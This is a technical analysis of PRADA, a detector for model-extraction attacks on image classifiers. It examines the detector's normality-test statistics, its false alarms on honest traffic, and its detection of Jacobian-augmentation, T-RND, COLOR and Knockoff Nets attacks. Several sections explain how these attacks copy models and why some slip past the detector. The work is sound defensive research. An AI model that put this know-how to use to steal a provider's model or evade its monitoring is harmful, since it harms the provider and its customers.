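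Some papers that cite PRADA refer to the first version, which is easy to confuse with the published one because the two use similar notation. In the 2018 text, $W$ is the window length and $\Delta$ is the limit on $r$, with an alarm when $r$ rises above it. In the published text, $W$ is the Shapiro-Wilk statistic and $\delta$ is the threshold, with an alarm when $W$ falls below it. A paper that gives a window of 25 and a limit of 0.75 used the first version, and one that mentions Shapiro-Wilk used the second. The difference especially affects speed comparisons. The timings by Hanzlik and colleagues come from the 2018 version, so they leave out the time needed to repeat the normality test on an ever longer list.

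## Why ordinary traffic should pass, and when it does not

PRADA can work only if $W$ stays high for honest clients, so their distances must look at least roughly normal. Juuti and colleagues support this assumption with a short geometrical argument and simulated clients. The simulations are better evidence because the geometrical result applies to a different kind of distance from those in $D$.

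### The argument for normality

Juuti and colleagues start from the claim that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost fits a normal distribution. A classifier's inputs also come from a bounded space, since every pixel has a lowest and a highest possible value. They expected an honest client to send inputs in a "natural and consistent manner", so that the distances between them would also be close to normal. Synthetic queries, which an attacker places at chosen distances from earlier ones, should break that pattern.

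The claim about pairs holds for points with many independent coordinates. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem. For example, two 784-pixel images with every pixel chosen at random between 0 and 1 are about 11.4 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. *Entropy of Random Geometric Graphs in High and Low Dimensions* (2025) gives a theorem of this kind for high-dimensional cubes, and *Limit theorems for the distance between two random points in $l_p^n$-balls* (2025) proves one for a wider family of shapes.

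Juuti and colleagues cite a textbook on geometric probability and a paper by Philip. *The Probability Distribution of the Distance Between Two Random Points* (2007) derives the exact distribution for a three-dimensional box. In a cube with sides of length 1, the average distance is 0.66, and Philip's formulas imply a standard deviation of about 0.25. He doesn't compare his curve with a normal distribution, and he could not solve the integrals for four dimensions. His result therefore gives little support to a claim about images with hundreds of pixels.

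Real images also don't have independent pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a scanned digit tend to be both black or both white, so the scans vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow. The number of ways a dataset varies is roughly its intrinsic dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) found that this was much smaller than the number of pixels for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other collections. For scans of the digit 1, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives a likely range of 8 to 11. Seven of the eight methods it compared produced values between about 8 and 15, and the other produced 85. With around ten independent sources of variation instead of hundreds, the central limit theorem gives much weaker grounds for expecting the distances to be normally distributed.

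### Nearest neighbours behave differently from pairs

The larger problem is that each entry in $D$ is the smallest of many distances, not the distance between a random pair. The smallest of many values follows a different distribution from a typical one.

Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVET*, derive the distribution of such minimum distances for another purpose, which is to spot generative models that reproduce their training data. Take a fixed query $x$, and let $F_x(r)$ be the chance that a randomly drawn point lies within distance $r$ of it. If the server has stored $n$ queries, all drawn independently from the same source, the chance that every one of them lies farther away than $r$ is

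$$P(d_{\min}(x)>r)=\big(1-F_x(r)\big)^n.$$

Suppose $F_x(r)$, the chance that a stored query lies within $r$ of $x$, is 1%. The nearest stored query then lies within $r$ about 10% of the time with 10 stored queries, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300. As the growing set gets larger, the minimum distances come almost entirely from the closest 1% of pairs. Even if the middle of the pair-distance distribution looks normal, that is weak evidence about the shape of this lower tail.

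The formula is exact for one fixed query, but a client's list combines queries from both crowded and sparse regions. Szatkownik and colleagues show that putting the average of $F_x$ into the formula gives only a bound. Minimum distances tend to be longer than the averaged formula implies, unless every query has the same surroundings.

At small distances, $F_x(r)$ grows roughly like $c\,r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension and $c$ is a constant that depends on how crowded the region is. For data spread over a flat surface, for example, $d$ is 2, because doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area. When $n$ is large, this gives

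$$P(d_{\min}(x)>r)\approx e^{-n\,c\,r^d},$$

which is a Weibull distribution with shape $d$ and scale $(nc)^{-1/d}$. The shape parameter determines which way the curve leans. According to the guide by a statistics software company, Minitab's *Weibull distribution*, a shape of 3 approximates a normal curve, a shape of 1 has a long right tail and a shape of 10 leans the other way. An entry in an atmospheric-science glossary, *Weibull distribution*, puts the closest match to a normal curve at 3.6. The scale parameter stretches or compresses the curve, and here it shrinks as $n$ grows. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) notes the same tendency, that the nearest neighbours of a point get closer as a dataset grows.

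Juuti and colleagues don't make this calculation. The table below gives a rough version for a single class, assuming the whole curve is Weibull. The third column gives the value $W$ would approach as the list of distances grows, if all the distances were measured against stored sets of the same size.

| Intrinsic dimension | Long tail | $W$ | Fall in typical distance as the stored set grows from 10 to 300 |
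|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 0.97 | 82% |
| 3.6 | neither side | above 0.99 | 61% |
| 10 | left | 0.98 | 29% |
| 15 | left | 0.97 | 20% |

By this estimate, honest traffic to the digit model would have a $W$ of about 0.97 or 0.98. For data with a very high intrinsic dimension, Szatkownik and colleagues instead derive a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer left tail and a $W$ of about 0.94. So extra dimensions make pairwise distances more normal but, once the stored set is large enough, make minimum distances less normal.

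PRADA's $D$ keeps a client's whole history, so it mixes long early distances with shorter later ones. At 10 dimensions, the standard deviation at any moment is about 12% of the mean, so a 29% fall in the typical distance is more than two standard deviations. The early distances therefore add a right tail, which may partly cancel the left skew. The effect is modest for a client with a long history, because the typical distance falls by only 10% as the stored set grows from 100 to 300.

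Pooling the classes also mixes different distance distributions, since handwritten 1s, for example, presumably lie closer together than 8s. If two equally common classes have normally distributed distances with the same standard deviation, the combined distribution has one peak when their means are up to two standard deviations apart and two peaks when they are farther apart. The server also does not store queries close to earlier ones, so the stored set is more evenly spread than the independent draws the formula assumes.

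The Weibull form is reliable only for the shortest distances. Szatkownik and colleagues fitted it to at most the shortest 2% of distances on CIFAR-10 and the shortest 10% on ImageNet. When the distribution of distances had several peaks, they fitted only the first. $W$ depends on almost all the distances, so the table can't replace a measurement on ordinary traffic.

PRADA requires only that $W$ stay above $\delta$ for honest clients and fall below it for attackers, so the distances don't strictly have to be normal. A provider can check the first condition without any theory about random points.

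### The simulated clients

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on 30 simulated honest clients, five for each of six combinations of image source and model. Each sent 6,000 images picked at random from its source. The digit model received MNIST digits, US Postal Service (USPS) digits and random-pixel images. The traffic-sign model received GTSRB photographs, Belgian traffic signs and random-pixel images. The USPS and Belgian images show the same kinds of objects as the training data but come from different collections, so they test whether PRADA raises false alarms when honest clients' images differ from the training set.

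The team divided each client's 6,000 queries into 120 chunks of 50. The false-alarm rate is the share of chunks in which PRADA raised at least one alarm.

They also simulated a self-driving car that photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches. The GTSRB validation images contain 207 sequences of 30 photographs (6,210 in total), each showing a single sign from a decreasing distance. They sent all the photographs to the sign model five times, shuffling the order of the sequences each time.

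| Model | $\delta$ | Chunks with a false alarm | Traffic included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | all three sources |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | all three sources |
| Signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | all three sources and the sequences |
| Signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | all three sources and the sequences |
| Signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | all three sources, without the sequences |

On the digit model, the results fit the rough estimate of 0.97 or 0.98 for benign traffic. The sign model needed a much lower threshold. Distances for Belgian signs and random pixels stayed close to normal, but those for photographs from GTSRB itself deviated more. One reason may be that many of those photographs are dark. The PRADA paper illustrates how normal benign distances look on the sign model with a histogram of Belgian signs, one of the two sources that stayed closer to normal.

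### Why photograph sequences look abnormal

Successive photographs of the same sign are very similar, so most distances in a sequence are short. When the car reaches the next sign, the server compares the first photograph of that sign with stored pictures of other signs in the same class, and the distance is much longer. Juuti and colleagues attribute the low $W$ to this mixture of short and long distances, which is more spread out than a normal distribution.

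The long distances alone probably don't account for it, because only about one distance in 30 joins two different signs, and PRADA's trimming rule can remove a group that small before it computes $W$. The storage rule probably scatters the short distances as well. The server discards a photograph that lies within the class threshold $T_c$ of a stored one, so it may compare several successive photographs with the same early picture. As the car gets closer, the sign looks less like that picture and the distance grows. Eventually the distance exceeds the threshold, the server adds the new photograph to the growing set, and the next distance is short again. Over 207 signs, this would spread the distances across a wide range instead of clustering them around one average.

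Nothing about this customer is suspicious. A car camera is one of the most obvious uses for a traffic-sign classifier, and its pictures arrive in this kind of sequence.

### What the false-alarm rates mean for a customer

The false alarm rates in the last two rows of the table can't be compared directly, because the 0.6% at a $\delta$ of 0.90 includes the sequences and the 0.1% at 0.94 leaves them out. On the same traffic, raising $\delta$ can't reduce false alarms, since every $W$ below 0.90 is also below 0.94. Juuti and colleagues report that a $\delta$ of 0.94 produced a large number of false alarms when the sequences were included.

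Together, though, the two figures give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate for the sequences at 0.90. Without the sequences, the rate at 0.90 can be no higher than the 0.1% at 0.94. If the 0.6% is a plain average over four kinds of traffic, the sequences must have had false alarms in about 2% of their chunks.

The rate per chunk also understates the risk to a customer, who sends many chunks. If chunks were independent and each had a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 120 chunks would be

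$$1-(1-0.006)^{120}\approx 0.51.$$

On that assumption, about half of all honest customers would trigger an alarm within 6,000 queries.

Chunks are not independent, however, because each test uses the client's whole history. At query 3,050, the server tests nearly the same list of distances as at query 3,000, so a $W$ that has just fallen below $\delta$ is likely to stay there for a while. False alarms therefore come in runs, and a given number of them affects fewer customers than a calculation assuming independence implies. The first two chunks can't produce an alarm, since the server waits until it has more than 100 distances before testing.

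The published rates don't show how many clients triggered an alarm, which a provider needs to know if it blocks clients at the first alarm. For the sequences, a 2% rate comes to about 12 chunks, which could all have come from one of the five simulated drivers or been spread across all of them.

The effect of a false alarm rate also depends on how many honest customers a service has. With 10,000 honest customers and 10 attackers, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers will flag 100 of them, ten times the number of attackers.

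### What simulated clients leave out

The 30 clients came in groups of five, and the clients in each group drew their queries from the same collection. The MNIST test set, for example, has 10,000 images, so two clients who each pick 6,000 at random share about 3,600. The experiment is therefore closer to observing six customers five times each than to observing 30 different customers.

Apart from the sequences, these clients also did not imitate the habits of real customers, who might upload pictures sorted by type, replace a camera halfway through, or resend pictures after a failed connection. Suppose a customer's distances average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and a faulty script resends pictures the server has already stored, each adding a distance of 0 to $D$. If one distance in 20 is 0, the zeros lie more than three standard deviations below the mean, so the server trims them, $W$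 stays high, and PRADA does not flag the customer. If one in ten is 0, the zeros increase the standard deviation enough that the server does not trim them. $W$ then falls to about 0.7, far below any threshold in the experiments, and PRADA flags the customer.

Mixing image sources may be less of a problem. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence against model extraction, found PRADA "quite insensitive" to natural images from another collection, even when they made up 30% of the queries. An honest customer who combines two sources would probably pass, but the same tolerance could help an attacker avoid detection.

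The simulated traffic also contains only the behavior the team built into it. The car sequences lowered the safe threshold on the sign model, which the team discovered only because it thought to test them. Tests with random clients can't show how many other ordinary habits have a similar effect, and the experiments included no logs from a real service.

### Choosing delta from benign traffic

To set $\delta$ from the benign-only training period that Juuti and colleagues recommend, the provider would compute $W$ for each client after every query, once the client has about 100 distances, and record the lowest value that any client reached. This is the highest $\delta$ that raises no false alarm during that period, since an alarm requires $W$ to be strictly less than $\delta$.

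A single customer therefore sets the threshold $\delta$ for everyone. If one driver's photographs push $W$ down to 0.87, the provider has to use 0.87 for the whole service, even if every other customer stays above 0.95. As the provider observes more customers, $\delta$ can only fall or stay the same.

As in 2018, the team compared thresholds on the same simulated clients for which it reported results, so the 0.0% rates at 0.96 and 0.87 don't measure the rate for new customers. If new customers resemble the old ones, we can estimate their risk roughly. After the provider has observed $m$ customers, the next customer's lowest $W$ is equally likely to have any rank among all $m+1$, so it has a $1/(m+1)$ chance of being lower than everyone else's. For the 15 clients of the digit model, that is 1 in 16, or about 6%. To bring the chance down to 1 in 1,000, the provider would need to observe 999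 customers. The chance is higher for a customer who sends more queries than anyone did in the training period, because each extra test is another chance for $W$ to fall below $\delta$.

The provider has to be sure that the training traffic is benign. If someone copies the model while the provider is collecting that traffic, the attack lowers the recorded minimum, and the provider chooses a $\delta$ that lets similar attacks through later. A new service could restrict access to customers it trusts for the first few weeks, but those customers may not behave like the public.

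Juuti and colleagues could not find a threshold for the sign model that suited every case. At 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of their own attacks. At 0.94, it caught that attack, but a provider with cars among its customers could not use that setting. They concluded that PRADA "perhaps cannot be reliably deployed in all scenarios".

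## How well it catches Jacobian-based synthetic queries

PRADA was designed mainly to detect attacks in which the attacker turns a few natural images into thousands of synthetic ones by repeating the same small alteration. Papernot, Jha and colleagues introduced this technique, Jacobian augmentation, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) to make adversarial examples against a model they could only query. This requires a substitute model with class boundaries in roughly the same places as the target's, even if it classifies many images wrongly. They first tried sending random noise as queries, but the substitutes trained on the target's answers failed to learn.

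### How Jacobian augmentation makes queries

After the attacker has sent the seed samples and received their labels, each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains the substitute model on every image labelled so far.
2. For each of those images, the attacker computes how the substitute's score for the target's label would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes form one row of a matrix called the Jacobian.
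3. The attacker moves every pixel by the same fixed step, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The size of the slope has no effect.
4. The attacker sends the new images to the target and adds them, with their labels, to the training set.

If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, $\lambda$ the step size, $J_F$ the substitute's Jacobian and $\tilde O(x)$ the target's label for $x$, the next set is

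$$S_{\rho+1}=S_\rho\cup\big\{x+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big): x\in S_\rho\big\}.$$

The PRADA paper describes the step as a move up the gradient of the substitute's loss. Taken literally, this reverses the step's direction, because raising the loss lowers the label's score, but the distance is the same.

Each round adds one new image for every existing image, so the set doubles. Papernot and colleagues tested this against a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service. They started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached 6,400 images after six rounds with $\lambda=0.1$. The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

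Juuti and colleagues ran the same attack for ten rounds, which turned 100 seeds into 102,400 queries, only one in a thousand of them natural. For the traffic signs, they started with 430 seeds and ended with about 110,000 queries.

### The mark it leaves on the distances

If every one of an image's $n$ pixel values changes by exactly $\lambda$, the Euclidean distance between the old image and the new one is

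$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda^2}=\lambda\sqrt{n}.$$

With a step of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Jacobian augmentation moves a 784-pixel digit image a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. A traffic-sign image has 3,072 values across its three color channels, so it moves about 5.5. These distances don't depend on the image, the gradient or the round, so a long run of augmentation repeatedly adds the same distance to $D$.

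How far $W$ falls depends on the share of synthetic distances and on where they lie among the natural ones. The table gives rough values for long lists, assuming that the natural distances are exactly normal and that every synthetic distance is exactly three standard deviations below the natural mean.

| Share of synthetic distances | $W$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.80 |

On the digit model, 100 seeds spread over ten classes add 90 distances to $D$, since the first image in each class adds none. After 20 synthetic queries, 18% of the distances in $D$ come from synthetic queries. By this calculation, $W$ would be about 0.93, below the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.96 that the team used for digits. So an alarm after a few dozen synthetic queries is about what we would expect.

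### What blurs the spike

Real attacks don't produce one clean value. The histograms in the PRADA paper show spikes at several distances, for a number of reasons.

For digits, clipping is probably the main reason the distances vary. A pixel can't be darker than black, so trying to darken a black pixel leaves it unchanged, and most of a digit scan is black background. The effect shows up in adversarial examples the team made the same way, but with a larger step of 64/255 of the brightness range. On the team's pixel scale of −1 to 1, that step is about 0.50 and would move an image by 14.1 without clipping. The measured average was 9.2, as if only about 43% of the pixels had changed. The number of clipped pixels varies from image to image, so the distances vary too.

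Iterative methods split the step into several smaller ones and recompute the gradient after each. If the slope for a pixel changes sign along the way, the pixel moves partway back. The average length on the digits was almost the same as for a single step (9.3 versus 9.2), so any blurring must come from variation around that average.

Label changes also affect detection, because PRADA compares a query only with stored queries in its predicted class. If the target model classifies an altered 7 as a 1, PRADA measures its distance to the nearest stored query in class 1, not to the 7 it came from. That distance is usually longer than the attack's step. Labels will change fairly often because the attack looks for images near class boundaries.

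The parent image may also be missing from the growing set because the server discards queries that lie too close to stored ones. In other cases the nearest stored image is a sibling made from the same parent. Two siblings differ by $2\lambda$ in each pixel where their steps disagree, so they lie closer to each other than to the parent if the steps disagree on fewer than a quarter of the pixels.

New images can land on old ones. When Juuti and colleagues traced six successive steps on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, the single-step method began to produce overlapping points after the first step. An overlapping query has a distance near 0, which creates another spike. It is also wasted for the attacker, and the team suspected that this was why the copy's agreement with the target on random inputs stopped improving after 6,400 queries.

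Some regularity remains, because the steps still have a maximum size and most synthetic queries still lie near an image the client has already sent.

### The other attacks in the test

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA against three more attacks, which they call TRAMER, T-RND and COLOR.

TRAMER comes from the 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues and uses no natural images. It uses a quarter of its queries on random inputs and the rest on a line search for points on the boundary between two classes. One way to do this search is to take two inputs with different labels, query the point halfway between them, and keep halving the part of the line where the label changes. In the original experiments on small neural networks, the line search gave little benefit over random queries.

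T-RND is the team's own attack, designed to avoid the overlapping points. It uses the iterative method to move each image towards other classes picked at random. The set quadruples in each round instead of doubling, so five rounds turn 100 seeds into 102,400 queries. The detection tests used the larger step of 64/255.

COLOR, also the team's own, doesn't use the substitute model to make queries. For each color channel, it changes every pixel in an image by the same amount. The team thought it might help with the traffic signs because the seeds sometimes differed greatly in contrast. They tested PRADA against it only on the sign model, with a step of about 25/255. COLOR isn't a Jacobian method, but a full step in every channel also moves an unclipped image by $\lambda\sqrt n$.

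### How soon the alarms came

The team measured detection by replaying the queries from their earlier extraction experiments in the original order and running PRADA after each one. The table shows how many queries each attack had made when PRADA first raised an alarm.

| Model and $\delta$ | TRAMER | Papernot and colleagues | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not tested |
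| Digits, 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Signs, 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

TRAMER switched from random inputs to its line search after 5,000 queries. The other attacks switched from natural to synthetic images after 100 queries on the digits and 430 on the signs. On the digits, PRADA caught the two Jacobian attacks within 20 to 40 synthetic queries out of a planned 102,300. PRADA runs its first test at query 111, so it could not have caught them much sooner.

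The effect of the threshold is clearest for COLOR. It made about 120 synthetic queries before detection at a $\delta$ of 0.87, 50 at 0.90 and 10 at 0.94.

On the digits, TRAMER made 560 line-search queries before PRADA raised an alarm, at both thresholds. The trimming rule may explain the delay. Distances between random images vary very little, so the short distances from a line search lie far more than three standard deviations from the mean. The server discards these short distances until they make up more than a tenth of the list. After 5,000 random queries, that takes about 556 line-search queries, close to the 560 observed.

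The same reasoning doesn't work for the signs, where the alarm came only 20 queries after the switch. Twenty unusual distances among about 5,000 should barely change $W$. The count of 430 for the attack by Papernot and colleagues is also odd, because it equals the number of seeds. Taken literally, it means the alarm came on the last natural photograph, before the attacker had sent anything synthetic. The seeds are unlikely to be the cause, since T-RND began with the same number of natural seeds and raised no alarm at that point. All the counts are multiples of ten, which suggests rounding, but rounding by a few queries wouldn't explain a drop in $W$ from above 0.94 to below 0.87 so quickly. The team may have counted differently for the sign model. The table supports the claim that alarms follow soon after the switch, but the exact figures for the signs are less reliable.

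How soon PRADA detects TRAMER probably also depends on the query budget. If the replayed attack switched from random queries after 5,000, and these were a quarter of the total, its budget was 20,000. The full attack, with 102,400 queries, would start with 25,600 random ones, so the alarm would presumably come later. The delay would do the provider little harm, since even the full budget yields a copy that barely agrees with the target.

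*D-ADD* criticises PRADA on other grounds but describes it as effective against attacks that use Jacobian augmentation. Asokan, one of PRADA's four authors, said in a later talk, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, that synthetic data triggers the detection and that it is ineffective otherwise.

### The attack that PRADA missed

At thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90, PRADA never flagged T-RND on the sign model. Juuti and colleagues attribute this to T-RND's large step, which puts the synthetic images far apart, at distances similar to those between natural sign photographs, because the photographs also vary a great deal.

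The step alone probably doesn't explain why PRADA missed T-RND. A single spike in the middle of the natural distances still lowers $W$, though more slowly than a spike at the edge. By the same rough calculation as before, $W$ would be about 0.97 if the spike held a fifth of the distances and about 0.85, below both thresholds, if it held half. T-RND's synthetic queries far outnumber its seeds, so a single spike would hold well over half. The distances must therefore have been spread out as well as long. Clipping, iterative steps and changed labels would all spread them out.

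With a threshold of 0.94, the alarm came about ten queries after the switch from natural seeds to synthetic queries. That few queries can't have moved $W$ very far, so the natural seeds had probably already brought it close to 0.94. This fits the false alarms that the same threshold produced for honest clients with photograph sequences.

The abandoned 2018 rule flagged an earlier version of the team's attacks on the sign model after about 450 queries. The normality test may have performed worse in this case, although the two versions of the attacks weren't identical.

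The paper's claim that PRADA detects every earlier attack without false positives covers only the two attacks that others had published. On the sign model, the claim holds at a threshold of 0.87, but at that threshold PRADA missed T-RND, the best of the tested attacks at producing targeted adversarial examples, which are aimed at a particular wrong class. On the digit model, PRADA detected every attack without false positives at thresholds of both 0.95 and 0.96.

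Attackers are also likely to adapt. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the test and its threshold would need roughly three to ten times as many additional queries to avoid an alarm.

### What the attacker has by the time of the alarm

An alarm at query 120 comes after the attacker has already learned from the target's first 100 answers. How much the attacker learns from them depends heavily on how the substitute is trained. Papernot and colleagues used fixed settings and short training, while Juuti and colleagues used the seeds to search for the best learning rate and training length. The table compares copies made from ten seeds per class with copies made after the full attack of more than 100,000 queries. "Transfer" is the share of targeted adversarial examples that also fool the target.

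| Copy | Digits: agreement | Digits: transfer | Signs: agreement | Signs: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only, fixed settings | 40.0% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Seeds only, searched settings | 82.9% | 6.5% | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Full attack, Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Full attack, T-RND | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Full attack, COLOR | 88.9% | 6.4% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

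A few dozen synthetic queries would hardly improve a copied model, so the rows for seeds alone give a fair estimate of how good the attacker's copy is when PRADA raises an early alarm. Juuti and colleagues use these rows in the same way.

On the digits, an attacker with well-chosen settings already has a copy that agrees with the target 82.9% of the time, so blocking the client at that point denies the attacker only another 15 percentage points of agreement. PRADA's quick detection is therefore less useful than it looks to a provider worried that someone will use the copy instead of paying for queries. It is more useful on the signs, where a copy trained on the seeds alone reaches 32.0% agreement, about half of what COLOR eventually achieves.

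The benefit is clearer for targeted adversarial examples. Stopping T-RND after its seed queries would reduce the transfer rate from 39.3% to 6.5% on the digits and from 84.8% to 16.9% on the signs. However, T-RND on the signs is the one attack that PRADA missed at the lower thresholds.

Attackers can make adversarial examples without synthetic queries if any mistake will do. On traffic signs, 91% of these examples transferred from a copy trained on only 215 natural photographs, five per class, with only the top label visible. A detector that looks for synthetic queries could not have prevented this. The alterations were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, so a person might well notice them.

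More seeds also reduce the need for synthetic queries. With 50 natural images per class, the copy reached 93% agreement on the digits and 47% on the signs. Reaching 47% on the signs took 2,150 queries, while T-RND, starting from 430 seeds, needed about 110,000 to match it.

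## Why it misses attacks that use natural images

In the PRADA experiments, attackers started from natural images of digits or road signs, which the target models were trained to recognise. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) found in *Knockoff Nets* that the images don't have to match the target's task, provided the attacker has a lot of them. An attacker who sends only natural images never makes the synthetic queries that PRADA was built to detect.

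### How Knockoff Nets works

The attacker in this method doesn't know the target's architecture, what data it was trained on, or even what its classes mean. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker collects a large set of public images.
2. The attacker sends each image $x_i$ to the target $F_V$ and records the probabilities it returns for all the classes. After $B$ queries, the attacker has a training set $\{(x_i, F_V(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{B}$.
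3. The attacker picks a network for the copy, usually one already trained on ordinary photographs, and fine-tunes it until it returns similar probabilities for the same images.

Unrelated pictures are useful to an attacker because the model returns probabilities. Suppose a bird classifier receives a photograph of a beach with no birds in it and returns 40% tern, 25% gull and almost nothing for woodpecker. These probabilities show which shapes and colours the model associates with each species. The attack resembles knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, except that the developer normally has the original training data and the attacker doesn't.

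Orekondy and colleagues also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30. When they tried Tramèr and colleagues' approach on the more complex models they were targeting, the copies did no better than guessing.

### How good the copies are

Buse Gul Atli and the four researchers who developed PRADA repeated the attack in the paper that accompanies Asokan's talk. They built five targets by fine-tuning ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. Then they queried each target with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and fine-tuned a second ResNet-34 on the outputs. The table gives the share of test images that each model classified correctly, not the test agreement used in the PRADA experiments.

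| Task | Classes | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species (CUBS) | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina scans (Diabetic5) | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The results for objects and birds are close to the original results, in which the copies reached 75.4% and 68.0%. Overlap between the attacker's pictures and the task may help with Caltech, since 42% of its categories also appear in ImageNet. It can't explain the result for traffic signs, which share no categories with ImageNet.

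The attack works less well on some targets and with some query images. Asokan's group also tried it on a five-layer sign network of the kind used in the PRADA experiments, trained from scratch. That target classified 91.5% of test images correctly, but the copy classified only 54.5% correctly. When the group sent retina scans to the other four ResNet-34 targets, the copies' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%, presumably because retina scans all look much alike.

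Withholding the probabilities hurts the attacker most when there are many classes. In a separate comparison, showing the attacker only the top label lowered the copy's score from 54.8% to 18.0% for the bird model, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for the sign model. A provider whose model has a few dozen classes therefore can't count on label-only answers for protection.

### Why the distances look ordinary

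PRADA can detect Jacobian augmentation because the augmented queries add many similar distances to the varied ones between seeds. A Knockoff Nets client draws all its queries from the same collection of photographs and never changes method. The distances between each photograph and the most similar earlier one therefore vary smoothly, with no spike.

The formula for minimum distances requires only that the stored queries be independent draws from one source. Holiday photographs sent to a road-sign classifier meet this condition as well as photographs of road signs do. The distances from the two sources will differ in scale, which doesn't affect $W$, and somewhat in the shape of their distribution, but nothing about either source would make the distances cluster around one value.

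The target's task affects the calculation only when the server uses the predicted class to choose a growing set. Unrelated photographs may fall into the classes very unevenly. In the attack on the CIFAR-10 model, the target labeled few of the ImageNet pictures "deer" or "horse", and the copy later did worst on those classes. A provider might find this imbalance suspicious, but PRADA loses it when it pools the distances from all classes. The imbalance may still lower $W$ a little, since distances tend to be longer in classes with few stored queries, and mixing long and short distances can reduce $W$.

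The 2018 rule would probably also have missed the attack, because it relied on an abrupt change in how fast the growing sets grew.

A missed attack also takes up a lot of space on the server, because a Knockoff Nets client who never triggers an alarm keeps adding to the growing sets of stored queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used for these models in both Atli et al. and the PRADA paper, has 150,528 values. If the server kept half of 100,000 such images, about the share it kept for benign traffic, they would take up roughly 7.5 GB uncompressed at one byte per value.

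### Letting unusual customers through

PRADA misses these attacks because Juuti and colleagues wanted it to accept honest customers who send unfamiliar pictures. They therefore counted images from other collections, and even random pixels, as honest traffic. If the detector accepts random pixels sent to a digit classifier, there is no obvious reason it would flag photographs of beaches.

The decision has some merit. Someone searching a photo archive for pictures of road signs might send the whole archive to a sign classifier, though most of the photos would show no sign. These queries could be identical to those of a Knockoff Nets attacker. The two clients would differ only in what they do with the answers, which the server can't observe.

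The same decision means PRADA can also miss attacks that use only random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues described such an attack, and Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tried it with 100,000 queries in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. Their copy of a traffic-sign model classified 69.1% of test images correctly, compared with 50.7% for a copy of a house-number model and 25.3% for a copy of a clothing model.

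The sign result is surprising because random queries had worked so badly for Papernot and colleagues and in the PRADA experiments. The networks and training differed, so it is unclear how often random inputs are enough. When they are enough, PRADA would presumably miss the attack, because its queries would look just like those of the random-pixel clients that the team counted as honest.

### Measurements on natural-image queries

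Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran PRADA on Knockoff Nets queries in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, which introduced D-ADD. They sent Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures to a digit model and CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 model. The two CIFAR collections contain photographs of the same size but different classes. For each model, they plotted the distances and computed $W$ for one honest and one attacking client. The attackers had lower scores, but the gap was "subtle".

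They also measured how well PRADA separates attackers from honest clients across all thresholds, using AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack query as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table compares PRADA with a much simpler check, which treats a query as suspicious if the target's highest class probability is low. The last column gives the copy's accuracy when nothing interferes with the attack, with the target's accuracy in brackets.

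| Target model | Attacker's images | PRADA | Confidence check | Copy (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | 63.0% | 98.7% | 97.2% (99.3%) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST | 50.0% | 59.9% | 48.7% (90.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | 89.1% | 87.1% (94.3%) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 76.8% | 49.3% (74.5%) |
| Flower-17 flowers | Indoor-67 rooms | 97.5% | 84.4% | 82.4% (88.8%) |

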